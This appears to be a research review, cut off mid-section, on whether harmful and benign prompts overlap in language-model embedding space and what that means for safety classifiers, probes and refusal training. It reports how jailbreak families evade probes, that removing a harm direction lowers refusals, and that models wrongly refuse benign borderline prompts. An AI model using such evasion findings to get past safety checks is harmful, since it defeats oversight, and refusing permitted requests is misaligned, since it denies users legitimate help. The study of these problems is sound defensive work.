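# Do harmful and benign prompts overlap in a language model's embedding space, and what follows for safety classifiers and refusal training?

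## What overlap means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chat assistant is such a model trained further to answer requests. Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, such as one for a plan to commit fraud, and to answer the rest. Many also run a safety classifier, a program that flags dangerous prompts. Both the model and the classifier represent a prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding or a vector. One can picture it as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

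If the embeddings of harmful and harmless prompts lie in separate regions, a simple rule can tell them apart. If the regions overlap, any such rule will let some harmful prompts through or block some harmless ones. Some published studies find a clean separation, while others find disguised harmful requests in the same region as harmless questions that sound alarming. Other studies argue that a model has separate signals for harm and for refusal. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers apply the word "overlap" to different prompts, vectors and measurements.

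### Four kinds of prompt, and where researchers get them

A harmful prompt is a request that states its purpose openly and that the developer wants the model to refuse, such as a request for a business plan for a fake charity. A benign prompt is one that the model should answer, such as a question about baking bread. A borderline prompt is a benign prompt whose words or topic resemble those of harmful prompts, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about computers. A jailbreak is a harmful request that someone has reworded or placed inside other text, such as an argument that makes its purpose seem respectable, so that the model answers it.

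Researchers mostly take harmful prompts from a few public sets. AdvBench is a list of 520 direct instructions (Llorente-Saguer, 2026, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*). *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful requests, but only 200 are standard, self-contained text requests, modelled partly on AdvBench. The others concern copyrighted text or come with an image or a longer context. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful requests, 18% from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. JailbreakBench is therefore not a fully independent test of a classifier trained on AdvBench.

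Benign prompts usually come from *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a set of 52,000 everyday instructions that an OpenAI model generated in the style of 175 tasks written by people. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced UltraChat, a larger source with 1.5 million dialogues in which one copy of ChatGPT plays the user and another plays the assistant.

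Borderline prompts have to be constructed deliberately, because ordinary questions rarely provoke a refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts of ten types, including words with two senses, figures of speech, violent acts inside video games, definitions and historical events. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, such as replacing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process by having one model draft toxic requests and rewrite them into safe ones, then having a panel of three other models remove those that were still harmful. It contains 80,000 borderline prompts, with 600 toxic ones for comparison. A hard subset of about 1,000 consists of safe prompts that several of the strongest models of the time refused, so it is useful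 as a stress test but doesn't represent what users typically ask.

Measured overlap depends heavily on which harmful and benign prompts are compared. The harmful prompts in AdvBench differ from the benign ones in Alpaca in topic and tone as well as harm. They also differ in punctuation, since AdvBench prompts end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts mostly do not. For a stricter comparison, Chao and colleagues paired each harmful request in JailbreakBench with a benign one on the same topic. For example, a request for a plan for a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that misused donations. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) goes further, using pairs that share a topic and a similar form of request but differ in the action requested. Chao and colleagues concede that developers might disagree about whether a model should refuse some of their benign requests. Where developers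 disagree, no separation in embedding space can match everyone's labels.

### How a prompt becomes a vector

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Each successive layer of the model then recomputes every token's vector from its previous value and the vectors of the tokens before it. In "How do I kill a Python process?", the vector for "kill" cannot reflect the words "Python process" because they come later. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole request.

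A hidden state, also called an activation, is the vector for one token at one layer. A prompt of 20 tokens in a model of 32 layers has 640 of them, so a claim about "the" representation of a prompt has to name a layer and a position. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, use the final layer's state at the last input token, a common choice. "Last token" can mean the end of the user's request or the last of the fixed markers that chat software adds after it to open the assistant's turn. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, read the hidden states at both places. The position changes the geometry a good deal. Llorente-Saguer looked for the direction that best divides harmful from benign prompts within a single layer, once using the largest values across the prompt's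 tokens and once using the last marker. Both directions divided the prompts well, but they were about 73 degrees apart.

A sentence encoder is a separate, usually smaller model that produces one vector for a whole text, often by averaging over its tokens. Its developers train it on pairs of texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. These vectors can be shorter than a language model's hidden states. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) uses two popular encoders that produce 384 and 768 numbers per text, and two small language models whose hidden states have 896 and 2,048 numbers.

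Prompts that overlap in a sentence encoder need not overlap in a language model, because the two are trained differently. An encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, regardless of whether an assistant should answer them. It should therefore place two similar questions about stealing a car close together, even if only one is set in a video game. A chat model computes the first word of its reply from the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. If it reliably refuses one of those questions and answers the other, the two states must differ. Conversely, a jailbreak that the model answers may have a hidden state much like that of a benign prompt, while an encoder still places its text near other texts on the same harmful subject.

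### The measures, tried on one small example

An invented example with four-coordinate embeddings shows what each measure can miss. Harmful prompts have a mean of (10, 1, 0, 0) and benign prompts have a mean of (10, −1, 0, 0). The first coordinate is 10 for every prompt. The second has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The third and fourth represent topic and have a standard deviation of 3 in both classes.

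Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two class means have a similarity of 99/101, or 0.98. For individual prompts, the topic coordinates lengthen the vectors, and typical similarity falls to about 99/119 = 0.83 between prompts from different classes and 101/119 = 0.85 between prompts from the same class. The classes look nearly identical by this measure because they share a large first coordinate, which largely determines the angle.

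Real encoders have shared components too. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, measured the average cosine between randomly paired prompts in 11 encoders and got values from 0.09 to 0.72. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore striking in one encoder and ordinary in another. They correct for this by subtracting the random-pair average m and rescaling:

normalised cosine = (cosine − m) / (1 − m)

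The correction makes encoders comparable, but it still gives equal weight to every remaining difference between two texts, whether or not that difference relates to harm. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic concern in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, where they prove that cosine similarities in some simple linear models can be arbitrary, depending on technical choices in training.

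Nearest-neighbour measures ask which prompts lie closest to a given one. For a prompt p and its k nearest neighbours,

purity(p, k) = (neighbours with the same label as p) / k

and the average over a class gives the purity of that class. Purity can pick up irregular clusters that no flat boundary would divide. It also depends on what else is in the sample. In a set that is nine-tenths benign, a harmful prompt in a thoroughly mixed region has an expected purity of 0.1, against 0.5 in a balanced set. In the invented case the average squared distance is 36.5 within a class and 40.5 across classes, nearly all of it due to topic. With a few dozen prompts, most neighbours are therefore neighbours in topic. With many thousands, nearly every prompt has close neighbours of its own class, although the underlying geometry is unchanged.

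Many papers plot the embeddings in two dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses as its axes the direction along which the points vary most and the next such direction at right angles to it. In the invented case, the variances along the four coordinates are 0, 1.25, 9 and 9, so the plot shows the two topic coordinates. It captures 94% of the variance, yet the classes lie exactly on top of each other. Llorente-Saguer's measurements suggest that PCA could hide a separation in real models too. Across 12 models, the direction separating harmful from benign prompts lay about 82 degrees from the direction of greatest variance among benign prompts. The plots of Lin and colleagues do show two clusters in Llama models. They acknowledge that this is because they fitted the axes to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts that were alike in form and length, which left harmfulness as a main source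 of variation. A t-SNE plot keeps close neighbours close at the expense of larger distances, so the size of a cluster or the gap between two clusters means little.

The between-class share of variance puts a number on what such plots suggest. For two classes of equal size with means m₁ and m₀,

share = ¼ ‖m₁ − m₀‖² / (total variance)

Lin and colleagues report that in one Llama 2 model the first two principal components hold 50% of the variance and that 86% of this is between the classes, so between-class variance is at least 43% of the variance in the full space. For Gemma-7b the between-class share in the full space is 8%, and they conclude that the model cannot distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. That conclusion is stronger than the figure supports, because a low share means only that most of the variation concerns something other than the difference between the classes. In the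 invented case the share is 1/19.25, or 5%, and the classes are almost perfectly separable.

Subtracting one class mean from the other gives a direction to measure along:

w = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖,  score(x) = w · x

Subtracting one class mean from the other cancels whatever the classes share, and in the invented example it leaves only the second coordinate. Scoring each prompt by its cosine to the harmful mean alone would rank a harmful prompt above a benign one only about 61% of the time. Kadadekar found the same contrast in real data, using assistants' replies rather than prompts. He scored replies from two human-labelled collections by their cosine to the average safe reply. This ranked 46% to 55% of safe–unsafe pairs correctly, depending on the encoder and the collection, which is close to chance. Using the difference of means on the same vectors ranked 59% to 74% correctly.

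The length of that difference is a weaker guide than its direction. A distance of 2 between class means is large when the noise is 0.5 but small when it is 10, and the means can hide a minority of prompts that lie closer to the other class. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a prompt filter built on sentence embeddings, uses a minimum distance between class means as its condition for reliable classification, but it gave prompts from one jailbreak family, DrAttack, an average probability of only 0.05 of being harmful. The direction can mislead too. *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of questions from patients, warns that if two classes differ in topic, their mean difference may reflect the topic instead of the property of interest.

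A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. Most probes are linear. They multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, add the results, and flag a prompt when the total passes a threshold. This divides the space with one flat boundary. Two classes are linearly separable if such a boundary can divide them without error. In the invented case, the best boundary lies two standard deviations from each class mean, so a linear classifier that uses it is right 97.7% of the time.

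Accuracy is informative only when measured on prompts that were not used in training. With 2,048 coordinates and 200 training prompts, some flat boundary will fit almost any labelling of those prompts, even a random one. Accuracy also depends on the mix of classes, since a classifier that flags nothing is 99% accurate when 99 prompts in 100 are benign.

The area under the curve, or AUC, avoids the problem of the mix. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one:

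AUC = (pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher) / (all harmful–benign pairs)

with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1; the invented case reaches 0.998. AUC only compares scores, though, and a filter needs a threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports probes trained on XSTest with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench. At their default threshold they flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's hard benign prompts.

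The most useful measure of a working filter is its detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of harmful prompts it flags when the threshold is set to flag, say, 1% of benign prompts. In the invented case this is 95%. Real classifiers with an excellent AUC can do much worse. Llorente-Saguer's best directions had a mean AUC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful prompts at 1% false positives, while a nine-billion-parameter safety classifier with an AUC of 0.94 caught 30%. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of AUC weighted towards low false-positive rates, on the grounds that this range matters most in deployment. Even at a 1% false-positive rate, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a filter with 80% detection and 1% false positives will flag 8 harmful prompts and about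 100 benign ones in every 10,000. The detection rate is noisy on small sets, since 1% of XSTest's safe prompts is two or three prompts, and it holds only for the kind of benign prompt used to set the threshold.

Closeness, overlap in a plot and inseparability are three different things. The invented classes are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and they overlap completely in a PCA plot, yet a flat boundary separates them with few errors. Inseparability is the hardest of the three to establish, because a curved boundary might work where a flat one fails, and another encoder or layer might separate the classes better.

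### What sentence encoders capture about safety

Safe-Embed is the best-known study of sentence encoders in this setting. Kim and colleagues paired each of XSTest's 250 safe prompts with a similar unsafe prompt, writing one where XSTest had none, and computed the normalised cosine similarity of every pair in 11 encoders. A lower value means the encoder places the two prompts further apart. The average was 0.36 for figures of speech and 0.42 for words with two senses, so encoders do distinguish "killing time" from actual killing. It was 0.59 where only a safe setting, such as a video game, distinguished the prompts, and 0.64 for historical events, where a question about why something happened is paired with one that presumes it was right.

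In another test, they had GPT-4 make small edits to turn each of 939 unsafe prompts into five safe ones, then kept the safe version closest to the original. The average similarity between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the encoders. Within one family, it fell from 0.68 to 0.60 as the models grew from 110 million to 4.9 billion parameters. They also computed purity over ten neighbours for 12 types of harm. Requests for private data and prompts built on stereotypes clustered tightly, while prompts about disinformation, a broad category, were more spread out. This last result describes how harmful prompts group with each other and doesn't show where they overlap with benign ones.

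The prompts were short and in English, and none were jailbreaks. A larger limitation is that the main result measures how close harmful and benign prompts are, which does not settle whether a classifier can separate them. In Safe-Embed, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did worse on purity than a far smaller encoder, yet *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier on OpenAI's text-embedding-3 was highly effective at sorting Arabic prompts into safe and unsafe.

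Mishra and colleagues tested whether classifiers could separate harmful prompts from benign ones. They trained the classifiers on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts, using either a sentence encoder's vectors or hidden states from 15 language models. Nearly all the classifiers worked well on new prompts from the same sources, with AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 for the encoder. A harder test used 2,248 prompts reworded to look like the wrong class. Harmful requests were written in slang, framed persuasively or wrapped in a jailbreak, while benign ones were wrapped in a jailbreak or had an alarming word swapped in. The table gives medians over the 15 models, with hidden states read at the end of the request. "Caught" is the share of harmful prompts flagged when the classifier flags the same share of benign prompts as the model refuses, typically 4.5%.

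| Classifier | Input | AUC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Word counts | 0.75 | 24% |
| Linear | Sentence embedding | 0.79 | 33% |
| Small neural network | Sentence embedding | 0.81 | 35% |
| Linear | Hidden state | 0.81 | 32% |
| Small neural network | Hidden state | 0.81 | 36% |

Rewording the prompts made harmful and benign ones overlap in both spaces, and a curved boundary removed little of that overlap. A general-purpose encoder separated the two classes about as well as the hidden states of much larger models did, and slightly better with 500 training examples per class.

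Classifiers built on the two spaces, however, did not fail on the same prompts. On harmful requests in persuasive framing, the linear probe on hidden states had an AUC 0.11 higher than the linear classifier on sentence embeddings, and it had the advantage in all 15 models. The gap was wider for everyday instructions with one or two violent- or criminal-sounding words. With the threshold set on those prompts alone, probes on hidden states caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did, while the neural network on sentence embeddings caught about 3 points more. Both had trained on the same examples, so the hidden states held a distinction that the classifier could not extract from the encoder's vectors. But at that threshold, the linear probe reading the end of the request also flagged 59% of the benign prompts in jailbreak wrapping, while the models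 refused about 4% of these.

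## The view that models already separate harmful from benign requests

On one view, a chat model's hidden states already separate harmful requests from benign ones, and a simple tool can detect the difference. If so, a developer who wants a better filter can use those hidden states instead of teaching a model what harm is. The case for this view rests on an argument about how models generate text and on measurements of openly available models.

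### From behaviour to representation

Let h be the final-layer hidden state at the prompt's last token, from which a chat model picks the first token of its reply. Every token t in its vocabulary has a fixed weight vector u, and the model gives that token the score

z(t) = u(t) · h

Suppose a model opens its refusals with "Sorry" and its answers with "Sure". The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1, so

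P(Sorry) / P(Sure) = exp[(u(Sorry) − u(Sure)) · h]

The ratio exceeds 1 exactly when (u(Sorry) − u(Sure)) · h is positive. This condition defines a flat boundary between the prompts the model tends to refuse and those it tends to answer. Anyone with the model's weights can compute it without training a probe. A score gap of 3 makes "Sorry" about 20 times as likely as "Sure", so a model that reliably refuses a prompt must place it well on the refusal side. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) therefore study only the last token's state in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) take this as a sign that the space of these states has a linear structure.

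Real assistants refuse in several ways, so the boundary can consist of several flat pieces. A refusal and a compliant answer can also both start with "I", as in "I can't help" and "I'd be happy to", in which case the split appears a token or two later.

A more serious limit is that the argument sorts prompts by how the model responds, which may not match whether they are harmful. A successful jailbreak falls on the "Sure" side even though the request is harmful. A model that refused every prompt containing the word "kill", including benign ones, would also have such a boundary. Supporting the view therefore requires evidence that hidden states separate harmful from benign prompts even when the model's behaviour does not.

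Zheng and colleagues gave 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to eight chat models with about seven billion parameters each, sampling 20 replies per request. Llama-2-chat never complied with a harmful request. OpenChat-3.5 complied at least once with 67 of the 100, and Mistral-Instruct-v0.1 complied in 52% of its replies to harmful requests. Yet in two-dimensional plots of the final hidden states, a straight line largely separated harmful from harmless requests in both the permissive and the strict models.

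### Two clusters, and where jailbreaks fall between them

Lin and colleagues used the same 200 requests in their 2024 study. GPT-3.5 wrote the requests in pairs, one harmful and one benign, that share a verb and the form "How to ...". The two classes average 14.0 and 13.8 tokens. One pair covers how to construct a false narrative to deceive others and how to construct a sturdy bridge over a river. This matching rules out length and format as explanations for a separation, but large differences in topic remain.

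In their PCA of Llama-2-7B-chat, the first component explains 46.39% of the variance and the second explains 4.03%. Differences between the two classes account for 85.57% of the variance in these components combined. They must therefore account for at least 84% of the variance along the first component, even if they account for all of it along the second. This puts the class means more than four and a half within-class standard deviations apart on the first component. PCA doesn't use the class labels, so this gap can't be a result of fitting to them.

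Lin and colleagues' own results also count against their conclusion that Gemma-7B, whose between-class share is only 8%, cannot distinguish harmful from benign requests. Gemma complied with only 4.8% of AdvBench's harmful requests when they were stated plainly. If it also answers ordinary questions, the argument from behaviour implies that its hidden states differ between the two kinds of request.

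Their second finding concerns jailbreaks. They took the first 100 AdvBench requests, produced jailbreak versions from three families (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR), and projected the hidden states onto the line from the centre of the harmful cluster to the centre of the harmless one. The table gives average distances from the harmless centre along that line, so a smaller number means the prompts are closer to harmless ones. Distances can be compared within a row but not between models.

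| Model | Original requests | GCG: failed / succeeded | AutoDAN: failed / succeeded | PAIR: failed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85.0 | 72.6 / 45.5 | 74.9 / 46.1 | 37.5 / 28.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.1 | 49.3 / 27.9 | 38.9 / 29.2 | 26.7 / 24.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.4 | 41.7 / 39.4 | 44.7 / 35.1 | 29.3 / 27.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 71.5 | 40.7 / 38.3 | 61.0 / 43.5 | 33.9 / 35.9 |

In every combination but PAIR on Gemma, 11 of the 12, successful jailbreaks lie closer to the harmless centre than failed ones. In Llama-2-7B, the harmful and harmless centres are 90.5 units apart, so successful GCG prompts lie about halfway between them and successful PAIR prompts about two-thirds of the way to the harmless centre.

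Some of these averages are based on very few successful prompts. AutoDAN succeeded once against Llama-3-8B and five times against Llama-2-13B, and PAIR succeeded six times against each Llama 2 model. The pattern also holds only within a family of attacks. In all four models, PAIR prompts that failed lie closer to the harmless centre than GCG and AutoDAN prompts that succeeded. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues count an off-topic reply as a failure, so some failed PAIR prompts may have lost their harmful purpose when they were reworded.

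The result may mean that successful jailbreaks weaken the harm signal itself, or only that they suppress refusal. The first reading would count against the view that models represent a request as harmful even when they fail to refuse it. But the Llama models refuse nearly all the harmful requests and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so the line between the two centres mixes harmfulness with refusal, and a jailbreak could move a prompt along it by suppressing either one.

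Zhou and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion using classifiers instead of distances. At each layer of ten chat models, they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to classify prompts as normal, openly harmful or jailbreak. By the sixth layer, accuracy was between 97% and 99.8%. They infer that jailbreaks leave the early recognition of harm intact and disrupt a later step that links it to refusal. However, their data included no benign prompts in jailbreak wrapping, so a classifier could have scored just as well by detecting the wrapping, even if the model's internal state did not reflect the harmful request inside it.

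### Harm trajectories

A study from September 2026 follows the separation through all the layers of a model. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, first find a harm direction for each layer l:

v(l) ∝ S(l)⁻¹ [m₁(l) − m₀(l)]

Here m₁ and m₀ are the mean hidden states of harmful and safe prompts at the last token, and S is the covariance within the classes. Multiplying by the inverse of S gives less weight to directions in which prompts of the same class vary a lot. Mohammad and Bayazıt then compute p(l), the cosine similarity between a prompt's hidden state at layer l and the harm direction. The sequence of these values from the first layer to the last is the prompt's harm trajectory. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the trajectories of harmful prompts stay near zero until about layer 8, rise steadily through the middle layers, and reach 0.4 or more in the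 late layers. The trajectories of benign prompts stay flat or fluctuate around zero. Mohammad and Bayazıt report the same pattern in Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B.

Their detector, HERALD, reduces each trajectory to seven numbers, including its final value, its total rise, the share of steps on which it rises and the layer at which it first crosses a threshold. A neural network with 288 parameters then uses these numbers to classify the prompt. They trained it on WildGuardMix and tested it on held-out prompts from that collection and on seven other collections. The table below compares it with Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier with eight billion parameters. The scores are F1 averaged over the harmful and benign classes, and a perfect score is 100. For the harmful class, F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are truly harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are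 flagged.

| Test collection | HERALD, range over four models | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 97.4–98.6 | 98.1 |
| XSTest (borderline prompts and unsafe counterparts) | 90.8–95.8 | 93.9 |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 92.1–98.4 | 96.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.4–73.1 | 81.5 |
| ToxicChat | 62.7–74.6 | 78.9 |
| Average of all eight | 84.7–89.3 | 90.3 |

These are strong results for such a small classifier, though weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The paper gives Llama Guard 3 an average of 87.8, which would put HERALD on OLMo2 ahead, but the eight Llama Guard 3 scores it lists average 90.3. It also claims that HERALD beats every rival classifier on WildJailbreak with all four models, but only the OLMo2 version beat the best rival, ShieldGemma-2, which scored 96.9. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix also draw on a common source. On 412 jailbreaks chosen to be unlike the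 training data, the OLMo2 version fell from 98.4 to 95.7, still just ahead of Llama Guard 3 at 94.8.

In a harder test on unseen data, Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD only on a collection called Aegis. Its F1 score on XSTest was then 83.8 to 87.3, 8 to 11 points lower than after training on WildGuardMix, and its score on HarmBench fell by 9 to 13 points. HERALD still beat a linear classifier on the models' embedding layer, which scored 77 to 80 on XSTest after the same training. The harm direction thus carries over to borderline prompts from a new source, but is substantially less accurate there. F1 also doesn't show how many of XSTest's safe prompts the detector flagged. On purely benign collections it flagged under 1.5% of prompts on average, but mathematics, code and exam questions lower that average. On everyday Alpaca instructions it flagged 2.9% to 6.1%.

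The final projection value, p(L), alone gives an average F1 of 84.4 to 87.8 on the three models tested, and the other six features add less than two points. This fits the view well, since a single linear projection is nearly enough to match the full classifier. A control experiment weakens this evidence, because random directions in place of the learned ones still gave an average F1 of 77 to 80. Harmful and benign prompts in these collections evidently differ in so many ways that even an arbitrary projection captures much of the difference.

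The timing of the rise also suggests that the direction may respond partly to the unusual form of jailbreaks. In Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks cross the threshold at layer 7 on average, openly harmful requests at layer 14 and social stereotypes at layer 19. Mohammad and Bayazıt explain their success on jailbreaks by saying that such prompts reveal their intent gradually, but if that were the only reason, jailbreaks should cross later than open requests.

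They also tested whether the models use the harm direction, since a probe can find information that doesn't affect a model's behaviour. They removed the direction from the hidden states at the layer where the trajectory rises fastest, then gave the models 200 jailbreaks that they normally refuse. Refusals fell from 94.5% to 61% in Llama and from 93% to 58.5% in OLMo2. Removing the direction at layer 4 or layer 30 instead lowered refusals by at most 6.5 points. The direction therefore contributes to refusal, although the models still refused most of these prompts without it.

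### What the view predicts

If models already separate harmful from benign requests, a simple probe should find the separation from a few examples. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, after removing final punctuation that would otherwise have revealed the class. The direction separated HarmBench's and JailbreakBench's harmful requests from new Alpaca prompts with average AUCs of 0.96 across 12 small models. Against XSTest's safe prompts, the AUCs were 0.975 or higher. The XSTest comparison is easier than it sounds, because the harmful prompts came from other collections instead of XSTest's own near-identical unsafe versions.

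*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* used those unsafe versions. On types of XSTest prompt left out of training, its probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, so they picked up more than alarming words. Probes trained on four base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, also worked almost unchanged on the chat and reasoning models built from them, even though the harm direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. On OR-Bench, the advantage over text-only classification shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 AUC, and the same probes raised many false alarms.

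If this view is right, models that don't refuse should still separate harmful from benign prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that simple classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy within the first few layers of both base and chat models, in five model families with up to 70 billion parameters. They conclude that models acquire the distinction while learning to predict text, and that safety training only associates it with a response. Llorente-Saguer compared chat models with versions from which others had removed the refusal direction, and the AUCs for separating harmful from benign prompts differed by at most 0.003. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), probes reached AUCs of 0.907 to 0.944 on three base models and 0.946 to 0.976 on their chat versions.

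These results make the separation look robust, but they also mean that finding it in a model is no evidence that the model will refuse. The separation may also reflect topic rather than harmfulness. A base model has to represent a text's topic to continue it, and harmful and benign prompts usually differ in topic. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.834 to 0.846 on the prompts in *Refusal Localizes*, so vocabulary alone was enough to produce much of the separation.

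This view predicts that a model that complies with a harmful request already represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse it. The remedy would then be to strengthen the link between that representation and refusal. Zheng and colleagues tested this by adding a safety prompt, a short instruction to be helpful but safe, before each request. With the prompt that Meta wrote for Llama 2, the number of harmful requests that OpenChat-3.5 answered at least once fell from 67 to 12. In two-dimensional plots of the models' representations, the gap between harmful and harmless requests hardly changed, but both groups shifted in a direction associated with refusal. The share of harmless requests that Llama-2-chat refused at least once rose from 4% to 21%. The safety prompt seems to have made the models more likely to refuse without making them better at telling the requests apart, although the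 evidence on separation comes from inspecting the plots.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, observed the reverse change. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 10% to 20% in the smaller model and from 13% to 25% in the larger. A probe for harmfulness remained 98% accurate for both models. A second probe, trained to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

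Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of decision rather than perception. But their harmfulness probe only had to distinguish openly harmful requests from Alpaca instructions, which is easy. It could have stayed accurate by tracking topic, even if finer distinctions were lost. The effect also appeared only in these two models, not in a larger Qwen model, a Gemma model or a Ministral model.

### The prompts these studies leave out

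The cleanest separations come from prompts selected to be clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Zheng and colleagues discarded every pair whose harmless half GPT-3.5 refused, then removed other doubtful cases by hand. The discarded questions included how to cheat on a crossword puzzle and how to smuggle important documents past a security checkpoint. Such questions are the most likely to fall between the two clusters, so some of the empty space in these plots, and in those of Lin and colleagues, comes from this selection.

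Llorente-Saguer's prompts were all single messages in plain English, with no jailbreaks. HERALD was tested on jailbreaks, but it was weakest on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which Mohammad and Bayazıt think contain more implicit or context-dependent harm. A single harm direction may work better on open requests for something dangerous than on stereotypes or sarcastic remarks.

Some jailbreaks also appear to remove the harm signal that this view relies on. In *HARC* (2026), prompts from the CodeAttack family scored low for both harmfulness and refusal and were close to benign prompts. The harm signal partly returned once the model began its answer, but a filter that reads only the prompt would miss it.

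## The view that the hard cases overlap

On the opposing view, blunt harmful requests are easy to separate from everyday questions, but the separation fails for borderline prompts, which models wrongly refuse, and jailbreaks, which they wrongly answer. Studies that support this view find such prompts among those of the other class in embedding space. Some of these results show overlap, but others show only that a boundary fitted to easy prompts is in the wrong place for hard ones.

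### Changing the benign prompts

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, kept the harmful prompts fixed and changed the benign ones. They did not compare hidden states directly. They reduced each one to its entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. To get this number at an earlier layer, they applied the weights that normally turn the final hidden state into token probabilities. If these weights give each token v in the vocabulary a probability p(v), the entropy is

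H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Each position in a prompt has its own entropy, so entropy can rise or fall as the prompt goes on. The monotonicity score is the share of steps on which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is down in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and up in Gemma-7B.

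The table shows AUCs for monotonicity about 70% of the way through each model, averaged over three sets of openly harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT). JailbreakBench's benign prompts cover the same topics as harmful requests, while UltraChat's are mostly routine.

| Model | Benign prompts from UltraChat and WildJailbreak | Benign prompts from JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
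| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

In plots of 100 prompts per class at layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench separates well from UltraChat but overlaps substantially with JailbreakBench's benign prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score captures how a prompt is composed rather than whether it is harmful.

The averages combine two different outcomes. With AdvBench as the harmful set, Llama's AUC was 0.97 against UltraChat but about 0.53 against JailbreakBench, inferred from the reported average and the results for the other two sets. An AUC of 0.53 is little better than guessing. With StrongREJECT as the harmful set, the same change of benign prompts lowered the AUC from 0.79 to 0.09. An AUC of 0.09 means that the benign prompt got the more "harmful" score in 91% of pairs, so reversing the score would separate the two sets quite well. This second drop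 therefore isn't overlap, although Nikolenko and colleagues describe the whole decline that way. A score that tracked length or phrasing could behave like this. Nikolenko and colleagues list prompt length among the influences on entropy and leave a comparison with a length-based classifier to future work.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of benign prompts can determine whether a detector works. It is weaker evidence about where the prompts lie in embedding space, because two hidden states can be far apart and still have the same entropy. Another limitation is that the Llama and Gemma models were base models.

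Some of the overlap may come from how the prompts are labeled. JailbreakBench's benign prompts include a request for an email that asks a user for login credentials and another for a fictional biography of someone who commits identity theft. Nikolenko and colleagues say that the fictional framing does not remove the second request's harmful intent, which amounts to rejecting its benign label.

### Do borderline prompts have a region of their own?

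Two studies from 2025 appear to disagree about where borderline prompts lie. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on 100 benign Alpaca prompts, screened to exclude any that would provoke a refusal, and 100 malicious prompts from WildJailbreak. The classifiers accurately sorted new prompts of these two kinds, but they classed most of the 100 over-refused prompts from OR-Bench as malicious. Using 1,000 prompts per class gave the same result. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-refused prompts overlap malicious ones and that models have difficulty telling them apart.

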